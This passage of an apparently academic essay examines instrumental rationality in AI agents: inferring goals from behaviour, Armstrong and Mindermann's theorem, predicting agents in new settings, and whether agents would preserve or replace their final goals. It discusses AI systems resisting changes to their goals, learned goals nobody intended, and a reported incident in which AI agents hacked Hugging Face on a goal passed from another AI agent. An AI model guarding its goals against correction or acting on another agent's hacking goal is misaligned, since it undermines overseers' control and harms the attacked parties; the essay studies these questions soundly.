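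Jackson's case also shows that an agent should not simply choose the action most likely to be the best, a rule that a programmer might easily write by mistake. Drug A has no chance of being the best, while B and C each have a 50% chance, so an agent following this rule would pick B or C and risk killing John. An agent that maximises expected utility gives A, because the calculation includes how bad each mistake would be.

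### Explaining, criticising and advising

*Not knowing everything that matters*, an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, uses the example of a baby with a piece of candy to show that we need more than one standard for judging actions. Someone takes the candy and throws it in the dirt for fun, not knowing that it is laced with poison. This saves the baby's life, but the person is still selfish. A kinder person, also unaware of the poison, shows good character by letting the baby eat the candy, but the baby dies. A third person sees a label warning of poison but fails to conclude that the candy is dangerous, which is a different failing from selfishness.

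We need an agent's beliefs to explain why it acted, but we usually need its evidence to criticise its reasoning. The robot took A because its map favoured A, and the blockage explains only why it was late. Judging reasoning by beliefs alone would be too lenient because, as Kiesewetter points out, people could apparently escape a requirement just by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth. With machines, the criticism should often be directed at someone else. If a robot could not read the notice because its developer left out the text reader, the design is at fault, and the robot made good use of the information it had.

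Advice is different because the adviser often knows more. A dispatcher who can see a pallet blocking route A should tell the robot to take B, even though A is rational by the robot's map. Kiesewetter regards advice as the most serious problem for his own view, which ties what an agent ought to do to the agent's evidence. If a colleague knows that drug C is the cure, it is natural for them to tell Jill "you ought to give C", yet on her present evidence she ought to give A. His solution depends on the times at which such judgements hold. Others make "ought" relative to the information of the speaker, or of whoever assesses the advice. We can judge machines without settling this dispute, provided we state which knowledge we are using. Even advisers have only better evidence, not direct access to the facts, since the dispatcher's camera could be showing yesterday's picture.

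The Philosophers' Magazine considers this solution, in which "ought" keeps a single meaning and we add "given only what she believed" or "given only the evidence". The article rejects it because no fact settles what to do on its own. For example, whether someone ought to keep a promise depends on whether they made it freely, so there is no answer given only that they made it. The objection has some force against short lists of facts. It is much weaker against expected utility, because K also includes a probability for everything the list leaves open, such as the chance that someone forced the promise. But somebody has to supply those probabilities, and two people with the same list may supply different ones.

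### Limited computation

A chess computer knows the rules and has the whole board in its memory, so it has complete information about the position. It can still play a losing move, because it does not have time to follow every line of play. All three standards have problems with this case. Under the belief-relative standard, it is unclear whether the computer "believes" that the move loses if this follows from what it represents but it has not worked it out. Newell conceded the same difficulty for his principle of rationality. Under the evidence-relative standard, we have to decide how much the computer could have worked out. Under the fact-relative standard, the computer should play the best move even if nobody alive could find it.

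Utilitarians think that we ought to do whatever produces the most good. Some of them answer the objection that this is impractical by saying that we should maximize expected utility instead. The philosopher Fred Feldman uses a version of Jackson's case to argue that this change does not meet the objection, and he seems to be right. Jill has only three drugs to compare, but in most real decisions there are too many options and outcomes to list, let alone weigh.

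Thinking also takes time. By the map's figures, a robot that picked a route by tossing a coin would average 55 seconds, while one that compared the routes would take 50. If the comparison itself takes longer than 5 seconds, the robot should toss the coin. But it cannot know that the saving is 5 seconds without making the comparison, so its developer has to decide in advance how long it should think. We can fairly call an agent's choice of means poor only if it could have found a better one with the time and computing power it had. (Researchers who measure goal-directedness in language models try to allow for this by adjusting their scores for capability.)

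### The lamp or the desk

So far the robot's goal has been fixed and only its knowledge has varied. Often, though, we don't know an agent's goal and want to infer it from what the agent does. In training, the desk always stood beside a green lamp. Someone has now moved the lamp, and the robot carries the parcel to the lamp. It may want to reach the lamp, or it may want to reach the desk and believe that the desk is still beside the lamp.

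*MMToM-QA* (2024), a test of how well machines attribute mental states to people, models an agent's action as the product of its goal and its belief, so an observer has to infer both at once. With g for the goal, b for the belief and a for the observed actions, the reasoning follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence:

P(g, b | a) ∝ P(a | g, b) × P(g, b)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The explanations all predict the robot's trip equally well, so observing the trip does not change their relative odds. Observing a hundred more trips of the same kind would not change them either.

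Researchers usually get an answer by assuming something about the agent's beliefs. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) starts from a fuller version of this formula and assumes that the agent has perfect knowledge of its surroundings. Under that assumption, our robot must want the lamp, since it would know where the desk was. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) instead treats people's apparently poor actions as resulting from false beliefs about how their actions affect the world. It estimates those beliefs from behaviour and uses them to infer what the people intended. If we applied the same approach to beliefs about location, the robot could want the desk but be wrong about where it is. The robot's movements are the same in both cases, so the answer depends on what we assume about its beliefs.

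We can do better by changing what the robot believes. Suppose we tell it where the desk is and send it out again. If it wanted the desk all along, it should now go there, and if it wants the lamp, it has no reason to change course. Say that we began by thinking the two explanations equally likely, and that a robot that wanted the desk would understand and use our message nine times in ten. If the robot goes to the lamp again, the probability that it wants the lamp rises from 0.5 to

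0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

The figure depends on our guess about how well the robot uses messages. If it cannot connect the message to its map, or has learned to ignore messages, a robot that wants the desk will also go to the lamp, so seeing it go there would teach us nothing about which one it wants. A trip to the desk would not settle the question either. If the lamp is out of sight at the start of the second run, a robot that wants the lamp might head for the desk, because it has only found lamps beside desks. Or the robot might want to go wherever the latest message directs it.

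Even when the lamp and the desk are both in plain view, the robot might go to the lamp because it wants to deliver to the right place and believes the lamp marks that place. Each new test can rule out some combinations of goal and belief, but only if researchers assume something about how the robot perceives and learns. They can also look for the belief inside the network, a method discussed in the section on measuring goal-directedness in language-model agents.

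### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of machine learning methods for inferring an agent's objective from its actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this problem is ambiguous because several reward functions can make the same policy optimal. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as whether an agent gets 1 or 2 points per delivery, since its best policy is the same either way. Observers can remove much of the rest by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments.

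Most methods also take the agent's environment as given. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) drops this assumption and attributes goals and beliefs together from the policy alone. It studies only the formal properties of these attributions, because computing them in practice would probably be infeasible.

Agents that make mistakes create a worse ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into two parts. The reward function R describes what the agent wants. The planner p is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including the agent's biases, false beliefs and limited foresight. Together they produce the policy π:

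p(R) = π

Their first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs π. So even an observer who knows the environment and the whole policy, and can therefore predict every action, cannot rule out any reward function. The robot at the lamp might want the desk, the lamp or something unrelated to either, depending on how irrational its planner is.

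This matters for a machine that tries to help people by working out what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result by Tom Everitt and others about a policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy for a given reward function. Every policy has some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. A machine that can't rule out any reward function therefore can't rule out regret that large.

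The obvious reply is that nobody believes in such muddled planners, and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. The main result of the paper is that this does not work. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits the behaviour already contains the policy, since we can feed R to p and get π back, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. But three absurd pairs come very close to this minimum, because each needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code:

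- an agent that wants nothing, with a planner that outputs π regardless
- an agent that gets 1 for each action that π prescribes and 0 for any other, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward
- an agent with exactly the opposite rewards, and a planner that takes the lowest

The second of these is Shah's contrived utility function from the previous section, which is also among the simplest explanations of the behaviour.

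We can also turn the true explanation of the robot's behaviour into its opposite by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse it back. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is barely longer. Preferring simpler explanations therefore does not let us distinguish a robot that competently seeks the lamp from one that aims to avoid the lamp but always chooses the worst action for that aim.

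Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the explanation we would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable account of a person has to explain the size of each bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. The danger remains even if the conjecture is false, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one, and a helper that confused the two would work against the person at every step.

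The argument does depend on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the true explanation happens to be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann set this aside by considering only "reasonable" languages, a notion that nobody has defined satisfactorily. I would not expect the results to be rescued by this loophole, though, because

 reversing a sign takes very little code in any language that programmers actually use.

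People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions do not come from observation. A learned agent's training history can supply one. Training selected the robot for successful deliveries, so it is very unlikely to hate its destination and fail every time to avoid it. But the history does not help us choose between the lamp and the desk, because every delivery during training served both.

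### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Suppose we grant the observer what Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be missing. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that the agent is competent and that we know what it wants, and ask how well its past behaviour then predicts what it will do somewhere new. They make these assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it had a causal world model, meaning one that predicts what would happen if something in the world changed.
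- It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model.
- The observer knows the utility, which lies between 0 and 1, and has data on the results of every decision in the training environment.
- The agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of each decision in that environment.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In the training data, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half. Among the other 60 per cent, each treatment works for a third. A hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

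Treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice, but we can't be sure that the system will choose it. Patients whose blood pressure is naturally good may differ from the rest in other ways, such as fitness. The data contain nothing about how the other 60 per cent would respond to either treatment once the drug had changed their blood pressure. The system's model might predict that treatment 0 would then cure all of them and treatment 1 none. By that model, the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is

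0.4 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.6 × (0 − 1) = −0.4

so the system would choose treatment 0. A model with the opposite prediction for the 60 per cent fits the data equally well and favours treatment 1. The lowest possible advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is −0.8. Since either advantage could be negative, we cannot rule out either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition for when an observer can rule a decision out. In the simplest case, the agent has no other information about the situation, and the new condition was equally common in training under both decisions. The condition then reduces to

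P(z) × (1 + gap) > 1

P(z) is the share of the training data in which the new condition held, and the gap is how much better the alternative did in those cases. In the medical example this gives 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, which is too low. Since the gap can be at most 1, we can't rule anything out unless the new condition held in more than half of the training data. This requirement is hard to meet for the conditions people worry about most, which were rare or absent in training. Even if we knew that the robot wanted the desk, we could learn almost nothing from its training about where it expects to find the desk when the lamp is somewhere else.

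If the agent learns that the environment has changed but not how, no past behaviour can rule out any decision. Data from several training environments narrow the range of possible models, and knowledge of the causal structure can too, while weaker assumptions widen it. In one calculation, the medical system's two lowest advantages fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88 if its model is only approximately right about the training environment. They are −0.64 and −0.82 if the system pursues a stand-in for health that agrees with the real measure at least 90 per cent of the time when a patient is healthy. If we know nothing about how the stand-in relates to health, both fall to −1 and no longer rule anything out.

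These worst-case results show that a strange model is compatible with the data, not that the agent is likely to have one. A real medical system probably wouldn't assume that a blood-pressure drug reverses the effect of every treatment, so an observer who predicts treatment 1 may well be right. But that prediction relies on a judgement about which models are plausible, and that judgement didn't come from the agent's behaviour. For a safety guarantee, it needs other support, such as tests under the new condition or an examination of the model itself.

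### Recovering motives and values from behaviour

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule tested how much an observer can recover in practice, which theorems like these do not show. They had a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters in a text-based dungeon game. They assigned each character one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems", for 36 profiles in total. The belief systems were the moral alignments of Dungeons & Dragons, such as Lawful Good and Chaotic Evil. These are closer to values than to beliefs about the world, so the experiment does not test whether an observer can separate a goal from a factual belief.

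The characters crossed a grid of 100 rooms, where they met moral dilemmas and found objects they could take or leave. A golden idol, for example, was valuable but heavy, so characters had to choose between wealth and speed. Starace and Soule kept only games in which the character scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for acting in line with its profile. Further filtering left 10,338 games, which they used to train and test programs that predicted the profile from the record of play.

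The programs identified the motivation 98 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For the moral alignment, an LSTM, an older type of network, reached 24 per cent, and a transformer, the type behind today's language models, reached 34 per cent. Guessing would give 11 per cent. The programs recovered 97 per cent of the information about the motivation and 16.3 per cent of the information about the alignment.

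Starace and Soule attribute the difference to how directly each trait shows in behaviour. A character that wants wealth keeps taking valuable things, but one that helps a stranger might be acting out of kindness, following a rule or expecting something in return. Evil characters were easier to identify than good ones (43 per cent against 30.5 per cent on average), which fits this explanation because fewer motives lead to betrayal than to help.

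Some of the difference probably comes from the design, though. The objects were there to bring out the motivations, and neighbouring alignments overlap by definition. Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one game, a Chaotic Evil character was offered power over prisoners by a warden and reported him to the authorities, which scored 0.9 out of 1 for being in character. If the model was not playing the alignment in its prompt, no observer could have inferred that alignment from the character's actions.

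The high score for motivations also depended on having labelled examples from the same model. When Starace and Soule tested the trained programs on games played by three other language models, accuracy fell to 59–64 per cent on motivations and 11–22 per cent on alignments. The programs had learned from the labels how Llama 3.1-8B plays when it seeks wealth, for example, and this only partly carried over to the other models. Nobody has such labels for an agent whose goal emerged in training.

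## Whose goal an action is judged by

Even an observer who had worked out what a learned agent is aiming at would still have to decide whether to judge it by that aim. Several parties could have set the goal:

- the developer, who decides what the system is for and often writes the reward
- the user, who gives it a task
- the training process, which can leave a system pursuing something nobody chose
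- another AI agent, which passes on a task
- the agent itself, if it sets or revises its own goals

The warehouse robot carried its parcel to the lamp, although the desk was in plain view elsewhere. Suppose the developer found a light easier to detect than a desk, and so trained the robot with a reward for reaching the lamp. Suppose also that, after further tests, we are convinced the robot learned the goal of reaching the lamp.

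| Goal | Who or what set it | Verdict on the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Get the parcel to the desk | The operator | Failure: the parcel is in the wrong place |
| Collect the written reward | The developer, as a stand-in for the desk | Success: the reward fires at the lamp |
| Reach the lamp | Training | Success: the robot is at the lamp |

Here the trip to the lamp both earns the reward and achieves the learned goal. If the developer unplugged the detector, the trip would earn nothing but would still take the robot to the lamp. The operator could fairly complain that the robot is useless, but that wouldn't show that it reasons badly about means, since it may have found an excellent route to the lamp.

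People can also disagree about the goal when training has gone as planned. Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes software that monitors a user's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when it is unsure. This is sensible caution if the designers want people to seek help, but a user who only wanted an accurate reading of their condition could call it a fault.

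### The argument from design

Many people would deny that the last row of the table describes a goal of the robot's at all. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers fix an AI system's goals.
2. A goal that someone else has fixed is not one's own.
3. Instrumental rationality requires ends of one's own.
4. So an AI system is not instrumentally rational. It is only an efficient tool for other people's ends.

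Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, defends a view close to this. He thinks that an agent in any meaningful sense needs its own intention, an internal representation of its situation, a real alternative, a moment of conscious decision and responsibility. AI systems get their "intentions" from outside. A chatbot's answers vary because its developers built in some randomness, and if a system does not serve its purpose, its makers adjust it as they would any tool. Engineers who call a machine "autonomous" mean only that it is flexible in how it reaches a given goal. Rehak also worries that talk of independent agents distracts people from the companies and authorities that deploy these systems for their own purposes.

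### Whether designers fix the goals

Popa also traces an AI system's goals to its designers. She notes that engineers use "autonomous" to mean either running without human intervention or pursuing goals under changing conditions. A system that pursues goals may also set some, but she regards these as sub-goals on the way to what the designers want. The monitoring software in her example might learn for itself which phrases are warning signs, but it would still look for them because the designers wanted distressed people to get help.

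*Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) examines a stronger claim, that a machine can do only what its programmer decided in advance. Berkich finds this claim in an early paper by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who argued that computers cannot act. He says that, in her view, every program is like the notched plastic disk that steers a clockwork toy car, where whoever cuts the notches decides the route. But a machine with sensors is more like a car that cuts new notches in its own disk when it meets an obstacle. A machine can also learn by trial and error, or run programs that other programs wrote. Genetic algorithms mutate code, discard the versions that fail and build the next generation from those that succeed, so nobody needs to know how the surviving program works.

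Berkich's best example is the pair of Mars rovers, Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told them where to go, and they built maps, compared slopes and obstacles, and chose their own routes. This route planning refutes the toy-car picture but not Popa's position, because people still chose the destination. Even with a genetic algorithm, somebody chooses the test that determines which programs survive.

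The parcel robot is a harder case for Popa. The operator wanted the parcel at the desk, and the developer used the lamp only as a convenient signal. Nobody wanted parcels at the lamp. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, makes room for such cases: in his account, a highly autonomous system can develop new goals that its designer did not intentionally give it, much as a cat acquires new preferences over its life. (How training produces such goals is a matter for the section on trained systems.)

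Popa would probably call the trip to the lamp a design failure, as she does with an imagined Mars rover that learns to explore more effectively and then falls into a hole. In her view, the fall defeats the goal of exploring the planet, so the engineers should add sensors or a second machine that can help. This is reasonable, but it identifies only the standard the machine failed to meet. The claim that "designers fix the goals" is usually true if it means that designers decide what a system is for, but it is sometimes false for learned agents if it means that designers decide what the system's behaviour is organised around.

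AI agents can also get their goals from other AI agents. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey written to recruit mathematicians to the field, says that hundreds of agents got the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not from a human. The hack may still have been a sub-goal of some task that people had started the agents on, as a defender of the argument from design can answer. But then "designers fix the goals" means very little, because no designer had to want the hack, foresee it or know about it while it was happening.

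### Goals that come from someone else

Suppose that designers did fix every goal. Would that stop the goals from being the system's own?

Popa thinks an AI system may behave as if it followed a goal, but the goal belongs to the people who research, design and approve the system. In her view, animals differ from AI systems because biology explains their goals of survival and reproduction, and adult humans differ from both because they pursue their own goals.

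Nobody chooses all their goals. A cat did not decide to care about food, and a woman who became a doctor because her parents raised her to be one may now care about medicine as much as anybody. If goals that came from outside did not count as one's own, the cat and the doctor would have few goals of their own. Popa could reply that designers have purposes and evolution does not, but that would not separate designers from the doctor's parents, who had purposes too. Berkich reports that Baker herself later came to think that being made for a purpose does not lower a thing's standing. She mentioned rats that researchers steer through implanted electrodes and viruses that scientists engineer to kill cancer cells, and doubted that it matters whether we call these natural objects or artefacts.

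Dung offers a better way to describe the difference. He breaks agency down into five dimensions:

- goal-directedness, which in its minimal form means seeking certain states in many situations and holding on to them when something interferes
- autonomy, which means acting without someone else's prompting and relying on what one has learned more than on what one was given
- efficacy, the ability to affect the world without a go-between
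- planning over longer periods
- intentionality, or acting for reasons

A system can score high on goal-directedness and low on autonomy. A chess program is goal-directed because the intentional stance works on it, even though programmers gave it the game and someone has to start it. A pocket calculator is not goal-directed, because it doesn't keep seeking any state. Dung gives ChatGPT as an example of low autonomy because it does nothing until someone types a prompt. This fits early chatbots, but Levine points out that their successors browse the web, run code and carry out long projects. They therefore need far less prompting, though a person usually still starts them.

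If goal-directedness and autonomy vary separately, a system whose designer supplied its goal is less autonomous but no less goal-directed. People who say that a machine's goal is "not really its own" often make a fair point about its autonomy but wrongly conclude that it is less goal-directed.

### Whether means need ends of one's own

The means-end requirement applies to an end wherever it came from. A taxi driver who takes a stranger to the airport by the quickest road chooses her means well, although the stranger picked the airport. Her skill in choosing roads doesn't depend on why she adopted the passenger's goal. She adopted it to earn a fare, which a machine does not do, but she would show the same skill if she drove for no reason at all.

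Popa does not accept that AI systems are mere tools. She adopts an account of "minimal agency" from Barandiaran and colleagues, which requires a system to be distinct from its surroundings, to act in them by itself, and to do so according to some goal or norm. The monitoring software in her example can meet these conditions even though the goal remains the designers'. She objects to definitions that omit goals, such as that of the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders, which requires only interaction with an environment, independence and the ability to adapt. She thinks such definitions blur the difference between minimal agency and the agency of adult humans.

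Baker's early paper defends a more demanding version of the idea that rational action needs ends of one's own. She argued that acting requires forming intentions, and that forming an intention means thinking, approvingly, "I shall do this". That takes a first-person perspective, which no amount of third-person information about oneself can provide. Oedipus, for example, could seek the killer of Laius without realising that he was the killer. In her view, computers only transform inputs according to rules, so a computer that can identify itself as "the machine in bay 4" can never come to think of itself as "I".

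Berkich replies by challenging the account of intention, without addressing consciousness. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that someone acts with an intention when a favourable attitude to some result, and a belief that the action will bring it about, together cause the action in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" excludes flukes. For example, Smith boards a plane marked "London", meaning to fly to England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker quietly diverts it to England. Smith's wish and belief caused him to board, and he got what he wanted, but only by accident.

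Davidson's account requires a belief about what one's own action will achieve, but it does not mention a thought about "I". Berkich argues that this belief needs only some representation of oneself, not self-consciousness. He adds that Baker's condition is too strict even for people, because a caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it would lose time he needed to escape a sabre-toothed tiger. In later work, Baker allows that a dog can reason from its own point of view (it wants the bone, the bone is over there, so it digs over there) without any concept of itself.

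This seems right about intention, though Berkich calls the rovers' intentions the crudest sort and concedes that someone still has to show that a machine can have attitudes and beliefs of the kind Davidson meant. A defender of the argument from design could also appeal to Dung's dimension of intentionality, on which an agent acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. If "ends of one's own" means ends that one has reflected on in this way, perhaps no present machine has any, but neither do most animals. Yet a dog that walks round a fence to reach its dinner is choosing a good means to its end.

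### Origin, guidance and responsibility

Much of the appeal of the argument from design comes from conflating three questions: where a goal originated, whether it now guides the system's behaviour, and who is responsible for the results.

| Case | Where the goal came from | Evidence that it guides behaviour | Who answers for the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover driving to a chosen spot | Mission control | The rover plans new routes to the spot around obstacles | The mission team |
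| Parcel robot driving to the lamp | Training, by accident | The robot follows the lamp when someone moves it | The developer and the operator |
| Agents attacking Hugging Face | Another AI agent | The agents reasoned in writing about how to carry out the hack | The people who built and ran the agents |

We can't infer the other columns from one alone. People gave the rover its goal and nobody gave the robot its goal, but both goals now steer a machine, and people are responsible for both.

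Some philosophers doubt that people can be held responsible for what learning machines do. Popa discusses Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that the programmer of a learning machine does not know its exact code and cannot check it for errors, that the machine's operating environment shapes its behaviour more than its starting conditions do, and that nobody can control each of its actions. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame anyone for those actions, which leaves a "responsibility gap".

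Popa answers that the gap appears only if we look at the machine's operations and forget what people built it for. When the learning rover falls into its hole, the engineers would most likely take responsibility without being asked. A robot toy that learns to run around the flat and injures a child has arguably done what its makers intended, which was to entertain, but it has broken a safety norm they should have built in. If the monitoring software classifies a user as recovered too early, its training or programming was inadequate. Several parties may share responsibility, including the institutions that certified the product and the doctors who thought it suitable for the patient.

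These verdicts are sensible, but they do not depend on Popa's claim that the machine's goals belong to its designers. A dog's owner is responsible for its bite because the owner kept the dog and could have shut the gate, even if the owner didn't want anyone bitten and the dog had its own aim. So Rehak can hold companies accountable for the systems they deploy without denying that those systems pursue goals. Denying it could even help the companies, since a firm that thinks of its system as a mere tool has little reason to check what goals the system has learned.

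### Whether an agent may replace its final goal

The goals discussed so far come from outside the agent or from its training. Could an agent also set its own final goal, and would it be rational to do so?

Many writers on advanced AI, including Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have thought that a rational agent would refuse to change its final goal, however intelligent it became. On their view, the agent evaluates every action by its current final goal, including any action that would change that goal. An agent that wants paper clips can foresee that it would make fewer of them if it came to want cakes, so it will refuse the change. If this is right, the goal people give such a system at the start matters a great deal.

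Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that this rests on a mistaken separation between what an agent wants and what it understands. Suppose a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible has used up all the paper and all the people who might have used the clips. Whether a bent piece of wire still counts as a paper clip when nothing can ever use it as one depends on how the machine understands paper clips, and that will change as it learns. Totschnig also argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal gets its force from some value behind it, and it would drop a goal if it found no such value.

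The point about meaning is correct, and it shows that developers cannot count on a machine to keep interpreting their words as they meant them. This may be as serious as an agent replacing its goal, but the point does not show that an agent would do that. A courier who learns that "the town hall" now refers to a new building goes to a different place, but her goal is the same.

The claim about values is less convincing. A fraudster can understand why fraud is wrong and still want the money. Totschnig's conclusion follows only if seeing that a goal lacks justification makes an agent give it up. Some agents may respond that way, but understanding alone does not guarantee it.

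Dennis (2020), a computer scientist replying to Totschnig in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, gives more practical arguments against the prediction that goals will stay fixed. An agent can refuse only the changes it foresees. Its model of the world has to be simpler than the world, so it may install what looks like a better route planner and unintentionally change its goal. Real systems also do not always choose the action with the highest expected utility. A system short of time may take the first action that is good enough, and a cautious one may prefer a smaller but safer gain, so either might occasionally change its goal deliberately.

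Dennis also doubts that a fixed goal prevents full autonomy. She imagines a system whose fixed aim is the good of humanity. It makes paper clips while people need them and turns to something else when they have enough. Most people would call it autonomous even though its highest aim never changes. She compares such aims with the values that researchers already build into some systems as constraints, such as software that can veto a weapon's choice of target under the laws of war. If people can impose such values, they might have a machine that is both fully autonomous and friendly, but they lose that control if the machine works out its values for itself, as Totschnig expects.

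### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, question whether abandoning a goal is irrational. They distinguish means-rationality, choosing suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The prediction that rational agents will preserve their goals is supposed to follow from means-rationality alone, so that it holds for any agent. But they argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not neglect the means to any goal it has, because it has not yet failed at anything before the change, and the goal is no longer its own afterwards.

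The obvious objection is that the agent makes the mistake when it decides. In a LessWrong discussion titled *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. If she doesn't press the button while she still wants a blue wall, she is neglecting something she knows is necessary.

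Southan and colleagues had anticipated this. They accept that it is normally irrational for agents to deprive themselves of the means to their ends, but make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent then always stops having the goal before the failure occurs. The critic replies that agents are instrumentally irrational because they neglect the means, not because they fail to reach the end, and that Marian neglects the means on the first day.

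Both sides are partly right. On the wide reading of the means-end requirement, an agent can comply by taking the means or by dropping the end. If Marian still intends to paint the wall but does not intend to press the button, she is incoherent on the first day, as the critic says, but if she gives up the project that day, she is coherent throughout.

Would an agent that compares whole outcomes ever give a goal up? Participants in the discussion point out that this depends on which goal it uses to score the future. Suppose that a machine makes 10 paper clips a day and will run for two days. Tonight it can keep its goal, switch to baking cakes (it would bake 10 tomorrow), or switch to flashing a light, which it can do 1,000 times a day. With V₁ for its goal today, V₂ for its goal tomorrow, and s₁ and s₂ for what it produces on each day, the three options score as follows:

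| How the machine scores its options | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes | Switch to flashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By today's goal on both days: V₁(s₁) + V₁(s₂) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| By the goal it has on each day: V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) | 20 | 20 | 1,010 |
| By today's results only: V₁(s₁) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Only a machine that scores both today and tomorrow by today's goal has a reason to protect that goal. A machine that scores each day by that day's goal will quickly switch to an easy one, and a machine that considers only today has no reason to keep or change its goal for tomorrow. Several critics therefore suspected that Southan and colleagues were describing an extremely short-sighted agent.

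Southan replied that an agent need not be short-sighted to disregard a future failure. It can look ahead, judge by its present goal, and still regard the failure as irrelevant if it will no longer have that goal when the failure occurs. In his example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it, abandons the goal on Monday night, and declines a slice on Tuesday. His critic counts this as a failure, but Southan does not, because Ronya no longer has the goal on Tuesday.

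The right count seems to depend on what Ronya wanted. If she wanted to eat cake for as long as she felt like it, declining it on Tuesday doesn't frustrate her goal. Other goals have no such condition. A father who wants his daughter to be safe wants this even if he stops caring about her, so he would have good reason to refuse a pill that would make him stop. An agent with an unconditional goal can foresee on Monday that dropping the goal will lead to what it now wants to avoid. The timing argument works for conditional goals, but I think it fails for unconditional ones, at least when the agent chooses by expected outcomes.

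The argument would have limited consequences for safety even if it succeeded. Southan says that preserving a goal is usually instrumentally useful, and that the paper's claim is only that abandoning one is not irrational. This is not a prediction that AI systems will abandon their goals. He also grants that people will plausibly build systems that protect their goals for other reasons, for instance because humans protect theirs and developers have no good plan for useful systems that don't. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to consider an agent whose desires are chosen at random, and finds that instrumental rationality still gives it some bias towards preserving them. This is weaker than the "never" of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but it allows that an agent can change its desires without being irrational.

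### Uncertainty about the assigned goal

An agent whose final goal is to do what a person wants can also change what it is trying to do as it learns more about those wants, without replacing the final goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized this idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and researchers now call such models assistance games. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same payoff, which depends on a quantity θ that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as it watches what the human does. Because the payoff is shared, the human gains by making their wishes clear, and the robot gains by learning them. Russell's proposal for machines that are uncertain about human objectives builds on this model.

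Suppose the operator tells the parcel robot to use "the usual place". The robot thinks this means the desk, and has a 0.7 chance of being right. A correct delivery is worth 10 and a wrong one −20, since somebody will have to search for the parcel. The robot can find out which place is meant by asking the operator, but the lost time counts as −2.

- Acting at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
- Asking first: 10 − 2 = 8

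So the robot should ask. With p for the chance that it has understood correctly, acting at once is better only if

10p − 20(1 − p) > 8

which means that p must be above 28/30, or about 0.93. The robot would still do better to ask if the operator's answers were less reliable. If they were right nine times in ten and the robot always followed them, asking would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) − 2 = 5.

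But the robot has to rely on its own estimate of p, which can be wrong. If it puts p at 0.95, it calculates that acting is worth 8.5 and doesn't ask. If it understands such instructions only seven times in ten, it will average 1 per delivery, when asking would have earned it 8. Its choice of means is still correct given its beliefs, so a developer who wants it to ask more often has to improve its confidence estimates.

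The calculation also assumes that the robot's payoff is the operator's payoff. A robot that has learned the goal of reaching the lamp gains nothing from the operator's answer, so asking only lowers its payoff by 2, unless the operator would otherwise stop it. Even when designers model the problem as an assistance game, training still has to give the system the goal of assisting, and it can go wrong as it did with the desk and the lamp.

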